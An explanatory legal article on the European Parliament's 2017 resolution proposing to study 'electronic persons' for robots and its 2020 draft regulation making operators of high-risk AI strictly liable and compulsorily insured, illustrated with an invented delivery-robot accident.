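# The European Parliament on electronic personhood (2017) and strict liability for AI operators (2020)

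## How the Parliament can ask for a law, and who pays when a robot does harm

The European Parliament, the elected chamber of the European Union, has twice asked for EU rules on who must pay when a robot or an AI system causes damage. On 16 February 2017 it asked the European Commission, the Union's executive, to study several options, including eventually making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would have to pay for the harm they caused. In October 2020 the Parliament said legal personality for AI was unnecessary. It sent the Commission a draft law that would require operators of high-risk AI systems to pay for harm even without proof of carelessness, and to have insurance. Both texts were requests and did not change any country's law.

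### The Commission's right of initiative

Most EU laws begin as a proposal from the Commission. The Parliament and the Council, where the governments of the member states sit, then amend, adopt or reject it. Neither can start this procedure with its own bill. The Parliament has demanded a stand-alone right to do so, and the Commission has rejected the demand. Best (2020), in *The EU agenda and the right of initiative*, sides with the Commission, largely on grounds of "Better Law-Making", the EU's programme of consulting and assessing impacts before anyone proposes a law.

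If the Parliament considers that an EU act is required, Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) allows it to request, by a majority of its component Members, that the Commission "submit any appropriate proposal" (EUR-Lex, *Article 225*, 2016). If the Commission submits none, it must tell the Parliament why. Such a vote is usually called a legislative-initiative resolution. The majority is harder to reach than an ordinary one because it depends on the number of seats, not the number of votes cast. The Parliament had 751 seats in 2017, so 376 Members had to vote in favour, and abstaining or being absent had the same practical effect as voting against.

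Apart from its duty to give reasons, the Commission is free to decline, wait, or submit a proposal quite unlike the one the Parliament wanted. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a related dispute in *Council v Commission* (2015), after the Commission had withdrawn a proposal on financial assistance to non-EU countries. According to the commentary in Maastricht University's *Protecting the Community Method*, the judges denied the Commission a general veto over legislation but recognised that it decides whether to submit a proposal.

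An accident victim therefore cannot rely on a legislative-initiative resolution in court. The resolution has political weight because the Commission must answer it in writing and later proposals can borrow from the text of a detailed request. Parltrack, a public database of the Parliament's procedures, lists the Commission's 2017 reply as SP(2017)310.

### Fault, defect and strict liability

Civil liability is the duty to compensate another person for harm. The usual form in European legal systems is fault-based liability, which arises only if the defendant was careless or acted on purpose. A cyclist who runs a red light and knocks someone down must pay because she should have stopped. If she had ridden carefully and still hit someone, she would normally owe nothing, however bad the injury.

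Under product liability, by contrast, the producer of a defective product must compensate people harmed by the defect. Those people must prove the defect, but not that the producer did anything wrong. The EU harmonised these rules in the Product Liability Directive of 1985 (Directive 85/374/EEC).

Strict liability drops both requirements, so the victim has to show only the harm and its cause. In Germany, for example, the keeper of a car must compensate a pedestrian injured by the car even if the driver made no mistake, on the reasoning that whoever puts a dangerous machine on the road for their own benefit should pay for its accidents. Car owners throughout the EU must also be insured against third-party claims. Compulsory insurance is separate from strict liability, but the two are often combined because insurance makes it likely that the liable person can pay.

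Under strict liability, as the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) defines it, a victim would have to prove only that damage had occurred and that the robot's harmful functioning had caused it. The Parliament did not commit to this model. It wanted the Commission to compare it with a "risk management approach", which assigns liability to the person best placed to minimise the risk and deal with its consequences, whether or not that person acted negligently.

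All these rules assume a defendant who can owe something. Legal personality is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties. Human beings have it, and the law also gives it to companies. A company can own a warehouse, sign a lease and appear in court. If one of its lorries injures somebody, the victim can sue the company and collect from its assets, while the shareholders usually lose no more than they put in. A company can do all this without a mind, but a judgment against a company without assets is worth very little. A robot has no legal personality, so it cannot own a bank account and nobody can sue it.

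### A delivery robot swerves

In an invented example, a delivery robot that learns from experience swerves in an EU city in 2017, injuring two pedestrians and damaging a shop. Each pedestrian has losses of €1.5 million and the shop's damage comes to €300,000, for a total of €3.3 million. One company built the robot, another updates its software, and a third, a delivery firm, runs it.

Under fault rules, each victim must choose a defendant and prove that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused a loss. The pedestrians would have a good claim against the delivery firm if its staff had ignored a week of warnings that the robot was veering left, or against the software company if it had shipped an update without testing it. But suppose the staff maintained the robot properly, the update passed every reasonable test, and the swerve resulted from something the robot had learned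 on earlier trips. The victims could prove their losses and that the robot caused them, but they could not show that anyone was careless, so their claim would fail.

Under the 1985 directive, the pedestrians could also claim against the builder, but they had to prove the damage, a defect in the robot, and the causal relationship between the two. A product was defective if it was less safe than people were entitled to expect, and a court might well have found that a robot that swerves into pedestrians met that test. But the evidence would be in logs and code that the companies held. The builder could also escape liability by showing that the defect had probably not existed when it put the robot on the market, or that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Both defences are useful to the builder of a machine whose behaviour changes after the sale.

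The other two companies were harder to hold liable under the directive. Lawyers disagreed about whether software on its own counted as a product, so the updating company's position was uncertain. The delivery firm had produced nothing and would ordinarily fall outside the directive. The shopkeeper could not use the directive in any case, because it covered damage to property only if the property was of a kind meant for private use and the victim mainly used it that way. Any claim for the €300,000 fell under national law, which in many places depended on fault.

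### The gap the Parliament described in 2017

The Parliament explained the problem in the recitals of the 2017 resolution, the lettered statements of reasons that come before the requests. It defined a robot's autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out in the world without external control or influence, and added that this autonomy is "of a purely technological nature". In recital AB, it argued that the more autonomous robots become, the less they can count as simple tools of a manufacturer, owner or user, and the more doubtful it is that ordinary liability rules suffice. In recital AC, it asked whether robots fit the existing legal categories or need a new one.

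In recitals AF to AI, the European Parliament held that the traditional rules "will not suffice" where a robot can take autonomous decisions, since they would not make it possible to identify the party who must pay. It saw a similar problem in contract law, with machines that choose their counterparties and negotiate terms. It read the 1985 directive as covering only manufacturing defects and requiring the victim to prove damage, defect and causation. It argued that robots which learn from their own variable experience will behave in ways nobody can foresee, so that even with the directive the current law would leave some of their damage uncovered. The harder version of the delivery robot example is such a case, because no human was careless and the victims can't prove a defect.

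The gap was smaller than recital AF suggests. In recital AD, the Parliament conceded that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could already be strictly liable for what a robot does. In recital AE, it added that the existing rules on products and on harmful conduct apply to damage by robots. These statements are hard to reconcile with the claim that the traditional rules make it impossible to identify a responsible party. If national law makes the delivery firm strictly liable for the robots it runs, the firm is easily identified as the responsible party. Nobody could have predicted the swerve, which is a serious obstacle to a fault claim because carelessness generally means failing to guard against something foreseeable. It is much less of an obstacle to a strict liability claim, because the victim does not have to prove carelessness.

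Whether anyone was strictly liable for a delivery robot in 2017 depended on the country. French courts had long applied a general rule that whoever has custody of a thing is liable for the damage it does, so the two pedestrians would have had a promising claim there against the delivery firm. German law confines strict liability to the sources of danger named in its statutes, and a new kind of machine may or may not fall under one of them. The same accident could therefore leave victims with compensation in one country and nothing in another. This is a good argument for a common EU rule, but it does not show that there were no people or companies left to hold liable.

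The Parliament also read the 1985 directive too narrowly. The directive's test, the safety that people are entitled to expect, covers bad design and missing warnings as well as manufacturing defects, and a robot that can teach itself to swerve at pedestrians is at least arguably badly designed. The Parliament's stronger complaints were that such a defect is hard to prove and that the builder has defences. The wording of recital AH is also misleading. There the Parliament concluded from the directive's limits that a "strict liability or liability without fault framework may not be sufficient". The directive did not require proof of fault, but it did require proof of a defect. Its shortcomings are therefore no evidence against the kind of strict liability in the car example, where the victim has no defect to prove.

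### How the resolution came about

The Parliament's legal affairs committee set up a working group on robotics and AI in 2015. Mady Delvaux, a Social Democrat from Luxembourg, became rapporteur, the Member who drafts a text and steers it through, and presented her draft in May 2016. Six other committees gave opinions. On 12 January 2017 the legal affairs committee approved the report by 17 votes to 2 with 2 abstentions, according to MacSurfer's *Robot kill switches & legal status* (2017). The full Parliament then had to pass it by the absolute majority that Article 225 requires, according to Robohub's *EU needs to take the lead on regulating robots and artificial intelligence*, published at the time.

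On 16 February 2017 the Parliament adopted the resolution as a whole by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. It needed 376 votes in favour. The official minutes, whose Polish edition is the European Parliament's *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017), record this result, and EU Reporter's *#Robots and #ArtificialIntelligence* and Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* give the same figures. The official summary in the Parliament's Legislative Observatory, *Civil law rules on robotics*, wrongly gives 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, and Parltrack repeats the error.

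The vote of 451–138–20, which the Legislative Observatory reports as the final result, was on whether to keep the word "strictly" in recital AD, the passage about who could already be strictly liable for a robot's acts. The liberal group had asked for a separate vote on the word, and the Social Democrats had asked for a roll call. Without it, the recital would have said only that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could be liable, which nobody doubted. By keeping it, the Parliament conceded that they could already be strictly liable, which makes the liability gap look smaller.

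In another roll call, recital AF, which claims that the traditional rules will not suffice, passed by 547 votes to 45, with 16 abstentions. Parliament was more divided on social questions. The committee's version, *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2017), had included a recital on examining a tax on the work of robots, which the plenary rejected by 302 votes to 288. It also rejected, by 328 to 286, a call for a debate on new social models that mentioned a basic income. Delvaux was pleased that her report had passed but complained, in remarks quoted by EU Reporter, that a "right-wing coalition" had refused to consider the possible harm to jobs. In the same session, an amendment to delete the electronic person from the list of options narrowly failed, by 285 votes to 313, with 20 abstentions.

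## The electronic person: the 2017 suggestion and the 2018 letter against it

The electronic person was the last of six options in paragraph 59 of the 2017 resolution. The European Parliament asked the Commission to "explore, analyse and consider" the implications of all six when it assessed the impact of a future law. Options (a) to (e) concern insurance, funds and registration, none of which requires a new kind of legal person. Option (f) is the only one that would make the robot itself owe compensation, and the only one to which the Parliament added the words "in the long run".

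### The six options

- (a) Producers or owners of certain categories of robot would have to buy insurance, as car owners do.
- (b) A compensation fund would pay for damage that no insurance covered, though "not only" for that.
- (c) The manufacturer, programmer, owner or user would have limited liability if they paid into a fund or jointly insured the robot.
- (d) The Commission would consider one general fund or a fund for each category of robot, and a single fee at the time of sale or regular payments over the robot's life.
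- (e) Each robot would have a number in an EU register, where anyone dealing with it could look up its fund, the contributors and the limit of its liability for damage to property.
- (f) In the long run, at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become electronic persons "responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

Together these options could give a robot money to pay compensation. The companies behind it would finance a fund or buy joint insurance, and in return the law would cap their own liability. A victim could look up in the register how much money there was and where it came from. Under option (f) the victim could win a judgment against the robot and collect from the fund. The Parliament never presented this combination as a plan, and the Commission could have proposed the insurance, the fund and the register without making anything a legal person.

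The stray "not only" in option (b) is left over from Delvaux's May 2016 draft for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee. Under that draft, the fund could also have handled investments, donations and payments "made to smart autonomous robots for their services", so a robot could have built up its own wealth. The final text omits this second purpose, so the money would have to come from people and companies.

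### What changed between the draft and the vote

Under the 2016 draft, an electronic person would have had "specific rights and obligations", including the obligation to make good any damage. The Parliament kept that obligation and deleted the reference to rights. It also added the words "in the long run" and inserted "possibly" before the wider use of the status, for robots that take autonomous decisions or deal independently with third parties.

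The Parliament changed the rules on human responsibility even more. Under the draft, the more autonomous a robot was, the less responsible other parties should be. Under paragraph 56 of the adopted text, the robot's trainer should instead be more responsible the more autonomous the robot is and the longer its training. The Parliament added that "at least at the present stage" a human must be responsible, not a robot. It also warned against confusing skills a robot gains from training with those it learns by itself, which leaves some cases unsettled. The delivery robot learned to swerve on its own trips, so it may have had no trainer who could be held responsible for the swerve. Still, the draft came much closer than the final resolution to freeing humans from responsibility.

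### The delivery robot with a fund of €1 million

Suppose the delivery robot is an electronic person backed by a registered fund of €1 million. The two injured pedestrians and the shopkeeper no longer need to show that anyone was careless, so they are better off than under fault rules. But their claims, €1.5 million for each pedestrian and €300,000 for the shopkeeper, total €3.3 million. If the fund pays everyone the same proportion, each pedestrian receives about €455,000 and the shopkeeper about €91,000, leaving €2.3 million unpaid.

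The 2016 draft would have partly addressed this by capping claims for property damage, but not for other types of damage, at the limits of the fund. The shopkeeper could have recovered money only from the fund, while the pedestrians could have pursued the companies for whatever the fund did not cover. Because the draft also made strict liability the general rule, they would not have had to prove fault.

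In 2017 the Parliament dropped this distinction from option (c) and left the choice of liability model open. It kept paragraph 52, under which a future law must not restrict compensation merely because a non-human agent caused the harm, except in cases of damage to property. A court could therefore award each pedestrian the full €1.5 million. But paragraph 52 does not name anyone who must pay once the fund is empty, and the pedestrians could not collect from a robot with no money left. The back-up fund in paragraph 58 is for cases "where no insurance cover exists", and the Parliament did not say whether that fund would also pay when the cover was too small.

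What the pedestrians can recover depends on whether the robot's debt adds to the companies' liability or replaces it, and option (f) is compatible with both readings. If it adds to that liability, the pedestrians have an extra €1 million to draw on and can still sue the companies. If it replaces it, the robot, with its fixed budget, takes the place of three defendants with assets.

### Delvaux's defence

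In an interview with Weng (2016), *A European perspective on robot law*, Delvaux wanted the law to deal first with self-driving cars and drones and described an "e-personality" as an option "in a second step". In January 2017 she told the Parliament's press service that it would be limited, "at least where compensation is concerned", and similar to what companies have. EU Reporter also published that interview, as *Rise of the #robots*.

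Several Members were unconvinced when the plenary debated the report on 15 February 2017. The record, whose Hungarian edition is the European Parliament's *A robotikára vonatkozó polgári jogi szabályok (vita)* (2017), shows that most of the later objections were already being made. Dita Charanzová called electronic persons pure science fiction. Jiří Pospíšil objected that European law had recognised natural and legal persons for two thousand years and should not add a third kind so lightly. Marijana Petir, who had tabled amendments on the issue, warned that the status would release manufacturers and owners from responsibility. Kaja Kallas, unlike most critics, also disliked strict liability, because she thought both ideas would leave users passive. Delvaux replied that the report did not call for giving robots legal personality, only for the Commission to study the solutions under discussion.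 She was surprised that a parliament would refuse to debate ideas that scholars were already publishing in books.

A year later she explained the purpose more fully in Leaders League's *Mady Delvaux-Stehres (European Parliament)* (2018). Experts including Andrea Bertolini, a professor in Pisa, and Alain Bensoussan, a Paris technology lawyer, had proposed the e-personality as a way to raise a fund for victims of accidents in which nobody was liable because of a robot's autonomy. She rejected any suggestion of treating robots like humans, and she favoured the risk management approach.

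This accurately describes what the Parliament voted for, but it is less persuasive as a defence of the idea. Although a request for a study commits nobody, the Parliament chose which options to name, and it named electronic personhood without explaining how it would work.

### Nevejans and the open letter

Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France, had advised against the electronic person before the vote. The legal affairs committee had commissioned a study from her, *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, which she completed in October 2016. In it, Nevejans (2016) called the idea "as unhelpful as it is inappropriate" and argued that insurance, perhaps with a compensation fund, would compensate victims far more effectively.

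Nevejans returned to the subject in 2018 because the Commission was drafting its first strategy on AI and robotics, which, she told colleagues in *AI and Robotics* (2018), might include legal personality for autonomous robots. She wrote an open letter to the Commission in March, according to RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018). Her call for support mentioned more than 100 signatories. Delcker's *Europe divided over robot 'personhood'* (2018) reported 156 signatories from 14 countries on 11 April. The letter had 162 within days and 257 by 8 June. Besides lawyers and ethicists, the signatories included roboticists such as Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield and Raja Chatila, a former president of the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society.

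They wanted EU rules that protected users and third parties, but objected specifically to paragraph 59(f), which they called "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic" (quoted in Euronews, 2018). Delvaux answered in a press release on 13 April. Hansens reports in *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human* that she complained the experts had read only part of her report, which surprised her because some of them had contributed to the work behind it.

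### Overrated robots and traceable humans

The signatories argued that the case for electronic persons rested on an "overvaluation of the actual capabilities of even the most advanced robots", in the English wording quoted by Gizmodo Australia. They blamed this on science fiction and sensational press announcements. Their description was fair in 2018. Sharkey was particularly annoyed by Sophia, a humanoid show robot that had received Saudi citizenship and appeared at the United Nations, because he feared that lawmakers would believe what they saw.

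The simplicity of existing robots is a weaker objection to what the Parliament had asked, because it does not settle what the law should do about later ones. Option (f) was for the most sophisticated robots in the long run, and paragraph 51 looked ahead to developments "foreseeable in the next 10 to 15 years". The objection does show that there was no hurry, but Delvaux agreed with that.

The signatories also denied that liability for the damage would be impossible to prove. Roeland de Bruijn and Madeleine de Cock Buning similarly suggested at a seminar in Utrecht in May 2018 that it was still possible to trace the human involvement in a robot's actions, RENFORCE Blog reported. The post's author, who signed the letter after the seminar, added that the Parliament's definition of autonomy was too loose, because it requires a robot to act independently of external influence even though somebody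 has to build it. Kate Darling, a robot ethicist who had no part in the letter, compared robots to cats, which also make autonomous decisions without anyone holding them legally responsible.

This argument has a gap, because a victim who can identify the responsible human may still be unable to make them pay. The injured pedestrians know which companies to sue, but they cannot prove carelessness and may not be able to prove a defect. So the letter's signatories were right that the responsible people do not vanish, but too confident if they meant, as Delcker reported, that existing civil law was sufficient. Darling's cat example suggests a better answer. French and German law both make the keeper of a pet pay for the harm it does, even if the keeper did nothing wrong. A similar rule for robots would make a human or a company strictly liable, and the robot would not need to become a person.

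### Human being, company or trust

In the rest of the letter's legal argument, the signatories considered three existing models that a robot's status could come from and rejected each.

The letter's signatories argued that if the law modelled the robot on a human being, it would hold human rights, such as dignity, pay and citizenship, which would conflict with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Nevejans had made the same point in her 2016 study, with examples such as a robot that refuses to enter a dangerous zone, an agricultural robot that demands leave, and a care robot that wants a salary before it looks after an elderly patient. She was criticising the 2016 draft, and her worry made sense because that text referred to "specific rights".

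It has much less force against the adopted resolution. The law can give a legal person only the rights and duties that suit a particular purpose, as it has done for companies, which cannot marry or vote. An electronic person's main duty could be to pay compensation. To do that, it would need the rights to hold money, receive insurance payments and defend itself in court, but it would not need dignity or citizenship. James Hughes, a sociologist at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, raised a different objection. He accepted that current robots had no moral standing, but told Gizmodo Australia that future robots might deserve human rights, and that it was circular to argue that giving robots human rights would violate human rights. The Parliament did not base option (f) on whether a machine can have interests of its own.

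The comparison with a company is harder to dismiss. The signatories objected that a company has people who represent and direct it, and a robot does not. The law could require a robot to have a human representative, and Delvaux did say that a robot would remain a machine with a human backing it. But Nevejans had anticipated this reply in 2016. She argued that electronic personhood adds complexity and achieves nothing if there is a human behind the robot, and that otherwise a thing without thoughts or will would have to take part in legal life.

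Making a robot a legal person, as the law does with companies, would save victims time and money when the robot has several makers. An injured person would have one defendant to sue and one fund to collect from, while the makers argued among themselves about who should refill it. But an ordinary company can already own a single robot, insure it and answer claims about it, and a law can give victims a direct claim against an insurer or a fund. The company model could therefore be made to work, but it is difficult to find a task that requires the robot itself to be the legal person.

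The last model the signatories considered was the trust, an arrangement of English origin in which a trustee manages property for others. According to the translation in UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?*, they found it too complex and specialised, and objected that it would leave the question of liability unresolved and still need a human trustee as a last resort. Complexity alone is a poor reason to reject a trust, since any compensation fund needs competent managers. The need for a trustee is an argument against treating a robot as legally independent, but not against setting money aside for the people it harms.

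The letter also did not address whether the EU had the power to create such a status, which Sybe de Vries questioned at the Utrecht seminar. Article 114 TFEU allows the EU to harmonise national laws where the internal market requires it, but an entirely new civil law regime for robots would be hard to justify on that basis.

### A shell for manufacturers to hide behind

Even if electronic personhood were legally coherent, it could still be a bad idea if it let companies avoid paying for harm caused by their products. Sharkey called the proposal "a slimy way of manufacturers getting out of their responsibility", and Nevejans told Delcker that it would erase that responsibility. Delcker also reported that some manufacturers supported the change. Delvaux herself acknowledged to Leaders League that consumer associations and experts feared companies "might be tempted to take bigger risks".

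Under company law, a business can place a risky activity in a subsidiary with few assets, leaving creditors little to recover if something goes wrong. If robots were electronic persons, a robot could take the place of the subsidiary. Supporters answered that insurance or a fund would be compulsory, so there would be money to pay claims. Some imagined that the robot could contribute to the scheme from wealth it accumulated over its existence, though a robot that injured someone early on would have accumulated very little.

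Compulsory funding helps victims up to the amount the law requires. If the delivery robot were backed by €5 million, the pedestrians and the shopkeeper would all receive full compensation. No fixed amount covers every accident, though. Car insurance has limits too, but a careless driver normally still owes whatever the insurer does not pay. If the robot were the only debtor, victims would have no one else to claim the rest from.

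Even a large fund may still leave the companies with too little reason to prevent accidents. Suppose the software company paid €300,000 into the robot's fund when the robot went on sale and owes nothing more. It later learns that there is a one-in-ten chance of the swerve, and that €200,000 of extra testing would remove the risk. If the company had to bear the whole loss of €3.3 million, doing nothing would have an expected cost of €330,000, so the testing would be worth paying for. With its liability capped at money it has already spent, it saves €200,000 by not testing. The law would give it no reason to test, though it might do so to protect its reputation.

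Regular contributions that rise with the risk would restore much of the incentive, and insurers routinely set premiums this way. Option (d) mentions regular contributions, but the Parliament did not ask for them to rise with the risk. Funding could therefore answer Sharkey's objection if the required sum were high, the contributions rose with the risk, and a human or company remained liable for any shortfall. Such a scheme would protect victims just as well if the robot were not a legal person.

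### The AI agents of 2026

The claim that people overrate these machines has become less convincing. In April 2018 Delcker could write that the best systems excelled only in one narrow field, such as playing Go or recognising images. In late 2026, AI agents write software, use other programs and complete long assignments with little supervision, and the Parliament's period of 10 to 15 years has not yet ended. The case against electronic persons now needs a reason that does not depend on the machines' limited abilities.

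The argument that humans can be traced has lasted better. A business that deploys an agent usually has a contract with the company supplying the model, and both sides' records can help to reconstruct what happened. Reconstruction is harder when agents from several firms interact, or when an unidentified person runs a downloaded model. But electronic personhood would help little against someone who hides, because that person would be unlikely to register the agent and pay into its fund. Fault or defect is still as hard to prove as it was for the delivery robot, which remains a reason to consider strict liability.

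The 2017 scheme also fits software poorly. The European Parliament listed "at least a minor physical support" among the features of a smart robot, and Delvaux spoke of physical machines with sensors, but many agents have no body. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, who thought that machines might one day merit personhood, warned in 2018 that their makers could mass-produce and replicate them, so the rights they received needed careful thought. Copying also complicates liability, because one model can run as thousands of agents at once, and an operator can start or delete them within seconds. The register would have to specify whether the €1 million covered the model, each customer's system or each copy. If each copy counted as a separate person, an operator could give its riskiest work to a new one with only the minimum fund.

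## The 2020 draft law: strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators

By 2020 the Parliament had dropped the idea that a robot might pay for its own accidents. On 20 October it asked the Commission for a regulation, an EU law that applies directly in every member state, to make the people and companies operating AI systems pay instead. The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) sets out the request and includes a complete draft law in 15 articles. According to the Parliament's official summary, it passed by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, a far wider margin than in 2017. The rapporteur was Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat.

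In paragraph 7 the European Parliament noted that harm involving AI nearly always results from somebody building, deploying or interfering with a system, and that legal personality for AI was unnecessary. It conceded that tracing a harmful act back to a particular human decision may be impossible, so it proposed holding liable whoever creates, maintains or controls the risk, without anyone having to trace the decision. This is a stronger argument against electronic personhood than the one in the 2018 letter, which depended on being able to find the human cause.

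### The expert group's operator

Much of the design came from *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), a report by the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, whose independent experts the Commission had brought together. The group rejected legal personality because existing people or bodies can and should answer for the harm. It recommended strict liability for technology that operates in non-private environments and may typically cause significant harm, such as AI-driven robots in public spaces. It proposed holding the operator liable, meaning whoever controls the risk and benefits from the operation. If a frontend operator decides on the use of the system and a backend operator keeps defining its features, the one with more control should be liable.

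Dirk Staudenmayer, a Commission official, told the Parliament's legal affairs committee in January 2020 that the report was not the Commission's official position, according to Eurosmart's *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*.

Under Voss's draft of May 2020 for the European Parliament, only the "deployer", roughly the frontend operator, would have been liable as an operator, and backend operators would have come under the rules for producers. The final text covers both. It also departs from the expert group by making them jointly liable, so a victim doesn't have to find out which company had more control.

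### Operators and the blank list

Article 3 of the European Parliament's draft defines a frontend operator as any person or company that exercises some control over a risk of an AI system's operation and benefits from that operation. A backend operator continuously defines the technology's features and provides data and an essential support service. Control means any action that influences how the system operates and therefore how much it exposes others to risk. In the delivery robot example, the delivery firm is clearly a frontend operator, and the company that updates the software is probably a backend operator.

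Strict liability would apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if, operating autonomously, it has a significant potential to cause harm that is "random" and exceeds what people can reasonably expect. How significant that potential is depends on the severity and likelihood of the harm, the system's autonomy, and how and where it is used. For strict liability to apply, the system must also appear on a closed list in an annex.

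The Parliament left the annex for high-risk systems blank. Voss's draft had listed five kinds of system: drones, highly automated vehicles, autonomous traffic management systems, autonomous robots and autonomous cleaning devices for public places. That list was still ambiguous, since it placed autonomous robots in the "assistance" sector, but a delivery robot might belong to transport.

The Commission would fill in the list and review it at least every six months, with advice from a committee of national experts and stakeholders. Either the Parliament or the Council could block a change. In paragraph 21 of the resolution, the Parliament also wanted strict liability for a system that the Commission had not yet assessed, if that system had repeatedly caused serious harm. The draft articles do not include this exception.

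### What the operator would owe

The operator of a listed system would be liable even if the operator had been careful or the system had acted autonomously. The only defence would be that force majeure, an overwhelming outside event such as an earthquake, had caused the harm. The operator would owe less if the victim had contributed to the accident, and nothing if the victim alone was to blame. Agreements limiting a victim's rights under the regulation would be void.

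Under Article 4 of the European Parliament's draft, the frontend operator must insure the system's operations and the backend operator must insure its services. Existing compulsory insurance or a company's voluntary insurance fund is enough if it covers the draft's compensation limits. Compensation is limited to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property or for "significant immaterial harm" that leads to a verifiable economic loss. Injury claims expire 30 years after the harm. Claims for property or economic loss expire 10 years after the loss or 30 years after the operation that caused it, whichever comes first.

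The draft is inconsistent about whether the limit on compensation applies to each victim or to all victims together. In May, Voss had proposed shared limits of €10 million and €2 million for everyone harmed in the same operation. The Parliament lowered the figures and reworded the first paragraph of Article 5 to refer to "an affected person". It explained in recital 16 that the limit could be low because it concerned harm to a single person. But it kept Voss's second paragraph, under which the total compensation for several victims may not exceed the limit, and each claim is reduced proportionally if it would. The articles would bind a court, while the recital would only help to interpret them, so victims would probably have to share the limit.

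### The delivery robot, listed and unlisted

If the robot is on the list, strict liability applies. The pedestrians' claims of €1.5 million each total €3 million, which exceeds the €2 million limit, so each receives €1 million. The shopkeeper's €300,000 claim is below the separate limit for property damage and is payable in full.

| Rule | Each pedestrian | Shopkeeper | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voss's draft of May 2020, robot listed | €1.5 million | €300,000 | €3.3 million |
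| Final draft, robot listed, shared limit | €1 million | €300,000 | €2.3 million |
| Final draft, robot listed, limit for each person | €1.5 million | €300,000 | €3.3 million |
| Final draft, robot unlisted, operators disprove fault | nothing | nothing | nothing |

The pedestrians can demand the whole sum from either operator. Suppose the delivery firm pays the €2 million for the injuries, and a court finds that the firm had 70% of the control and the software company 30%. Once the pedestrians have received everything the regulation entitles them to, the delivery firm can recover €600,000 from the software company. If the software company is bankrupt, the delivery firm bears that €600,000 too.

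If the robot is not on the list, the operator is liable only for fault, but Article 8 presumes fault and the operator has to disprove it. The operator can do this by showing that it chose a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and regularly installed updates. In the harder version of the example, the delivery firm had maintained the robot properly, so it would probably owe nothing. The presumption helps victims who cannot find out what a company did, but not if the company was careful.

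An omission from the list could therefore cost these victims €2.3 million. It could also benefit them, because the limits do not apply to unlisted systems. If the delivery firm had skipped its updates, the victims could claim the full €3.3 million under national law. A careless operator might then owe more for an unlisted robot than for one the Commission had classed as high-risk.

The Parliament left out a recommendation that would have narrowed the gap. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies wanted a company that uses a machine in place of a human helper to be liable for the machine as it would be for the helper. If an employer would have to pay for a human courier's careless swerve, a delivery firm would have to pay for the same swerve by a robot, however well it had maintained the machine.

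Article 8 also applies to consumers, which is a further weakness. The owner of a robotic lawnmower controls a risk and benefits from the mowing, so he would be a frontend operator and would have to prove that he had selected, monitored and updated the machine properly. The European Parliament suggested in recital 18 that courts should expect less of consumers than of professionals, but the article makes no such distinction.

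### Random harm

"Random" is a strange criterion for listing dangerous machines. It most naturally means that the machine behaves unpredictably, and in May Voss had required the harm to be "impossible to predict in advance". On that reading, a robot known to injure one person in every 100,000 trips might not be high-risk, because its operator can predict the injuries quite well.

In recital 13 of the draft law, the European Parliament explained that when a high-risk system starts to operate, most of the people it might harm are unknown, like passers-by on a public square. It contrasted them with hospital patients and people at a sales demonstration in a small shop, who have usually consented to the system. This distinction makes sense because strangers cannot negotiate with the operator or stay away from a robot they have not noticed, and they have no contract to rely on if it hits them.

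But it is too narrow as a test of who deserves strict liability. A patient who agrees to robotic surgery does not agree to a malfunction, and may find fault as hard to prove as a pedestrian would. The patient will usually have a claim under contract or medical law, but that claim may also depend on fault.

The vague definition would do less damage than it first appears to, because victims and insurers would consult the list instead. The Commission would face the harder choices, since it would have to decide twice a year what belongs on the list. *Towards a Liability Framework for AI in Europe* (Buiten and Pullen, 2022) asked whether the definitions in the proposed AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, could serve as a model for liability or whether liability raises different problems. It does, because the Act's high-risk category includes systems such as software for sorting job applications,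 which can treat people unfairly but is unlikely to injure them physically.

The Parliament blurred this distinction by including economic loss from immaterial harm. If the Commission listed a system for assessing loans, an applicant whom the system had rightly refused might claim compensation for lost business, since strict liability does not depend on whether the refusal was wrong. The "random" criterion makes such a listing unlikely, because loan applicants are not passers-by. Still, strict liability suits physical injuries much better than losses of this kind.

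### Why the injured should bear the excess

The European Parliament wrote in recital 5 that victims need a right to "full compensation". Under the shared limit, the two pedestrians receive €1 million less than their losses. They recover much more than they would from the €1 million fund in the 2017 example, but they still bear the shortfall, even though they did nothing to cause the accident and the delivery firm was earning money from the robot.

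One reason to cap strict liability is that it falls on people who may have done nothing wrong. German law, for instance, caps what a car's keeper owes without fault, but someone with severe injuries can claim losses above the cap from a careless driver under ordinary fault rules. It is unclear whether the 2020 draft would allow this. Article 2 preserves additional claims under contracts and under the rules on product liability, consumer protection, discrimination, labour and the environment, but does not mention ordinary fault law.

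The other reason is that an insurer needs to know the most it could have to pay. That justifies limiting the compulsory insurance, but it does not require limiting liability. The law could require the delivery firm to insure for €2 million and to pay the remaining €1 million from its own assets. The Parliament encouraged member states to set up temporary funds for exceptional cases in which compensation "significantly exceeds" the limits. It gave the example of an event causing collective damage, and an accident that injured two pedestrians would be unlikely to count as one.

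### Insurance without a claims record

Insurers normally price a risk from past claims, and there are few for new AI systems. In his draft for the European Parliament, Voss expected the market to provide any new kind of cover that became necessary. The Parliament was much more doubtful in the adopted text. In paragraph 25, it warned that leaving compulsory insurance entirely to the market would probably lead to uniform policies with disproportionately high premiums, and that operators would choose the cheapest. It also rejected a publicly funded EU compensation scheme and asked the Commission to work with insurers on data and new models. It wanted to make insurance compulsory, but acknowledged in recital 22 that how the liability could be insurable still needed to be investigated.

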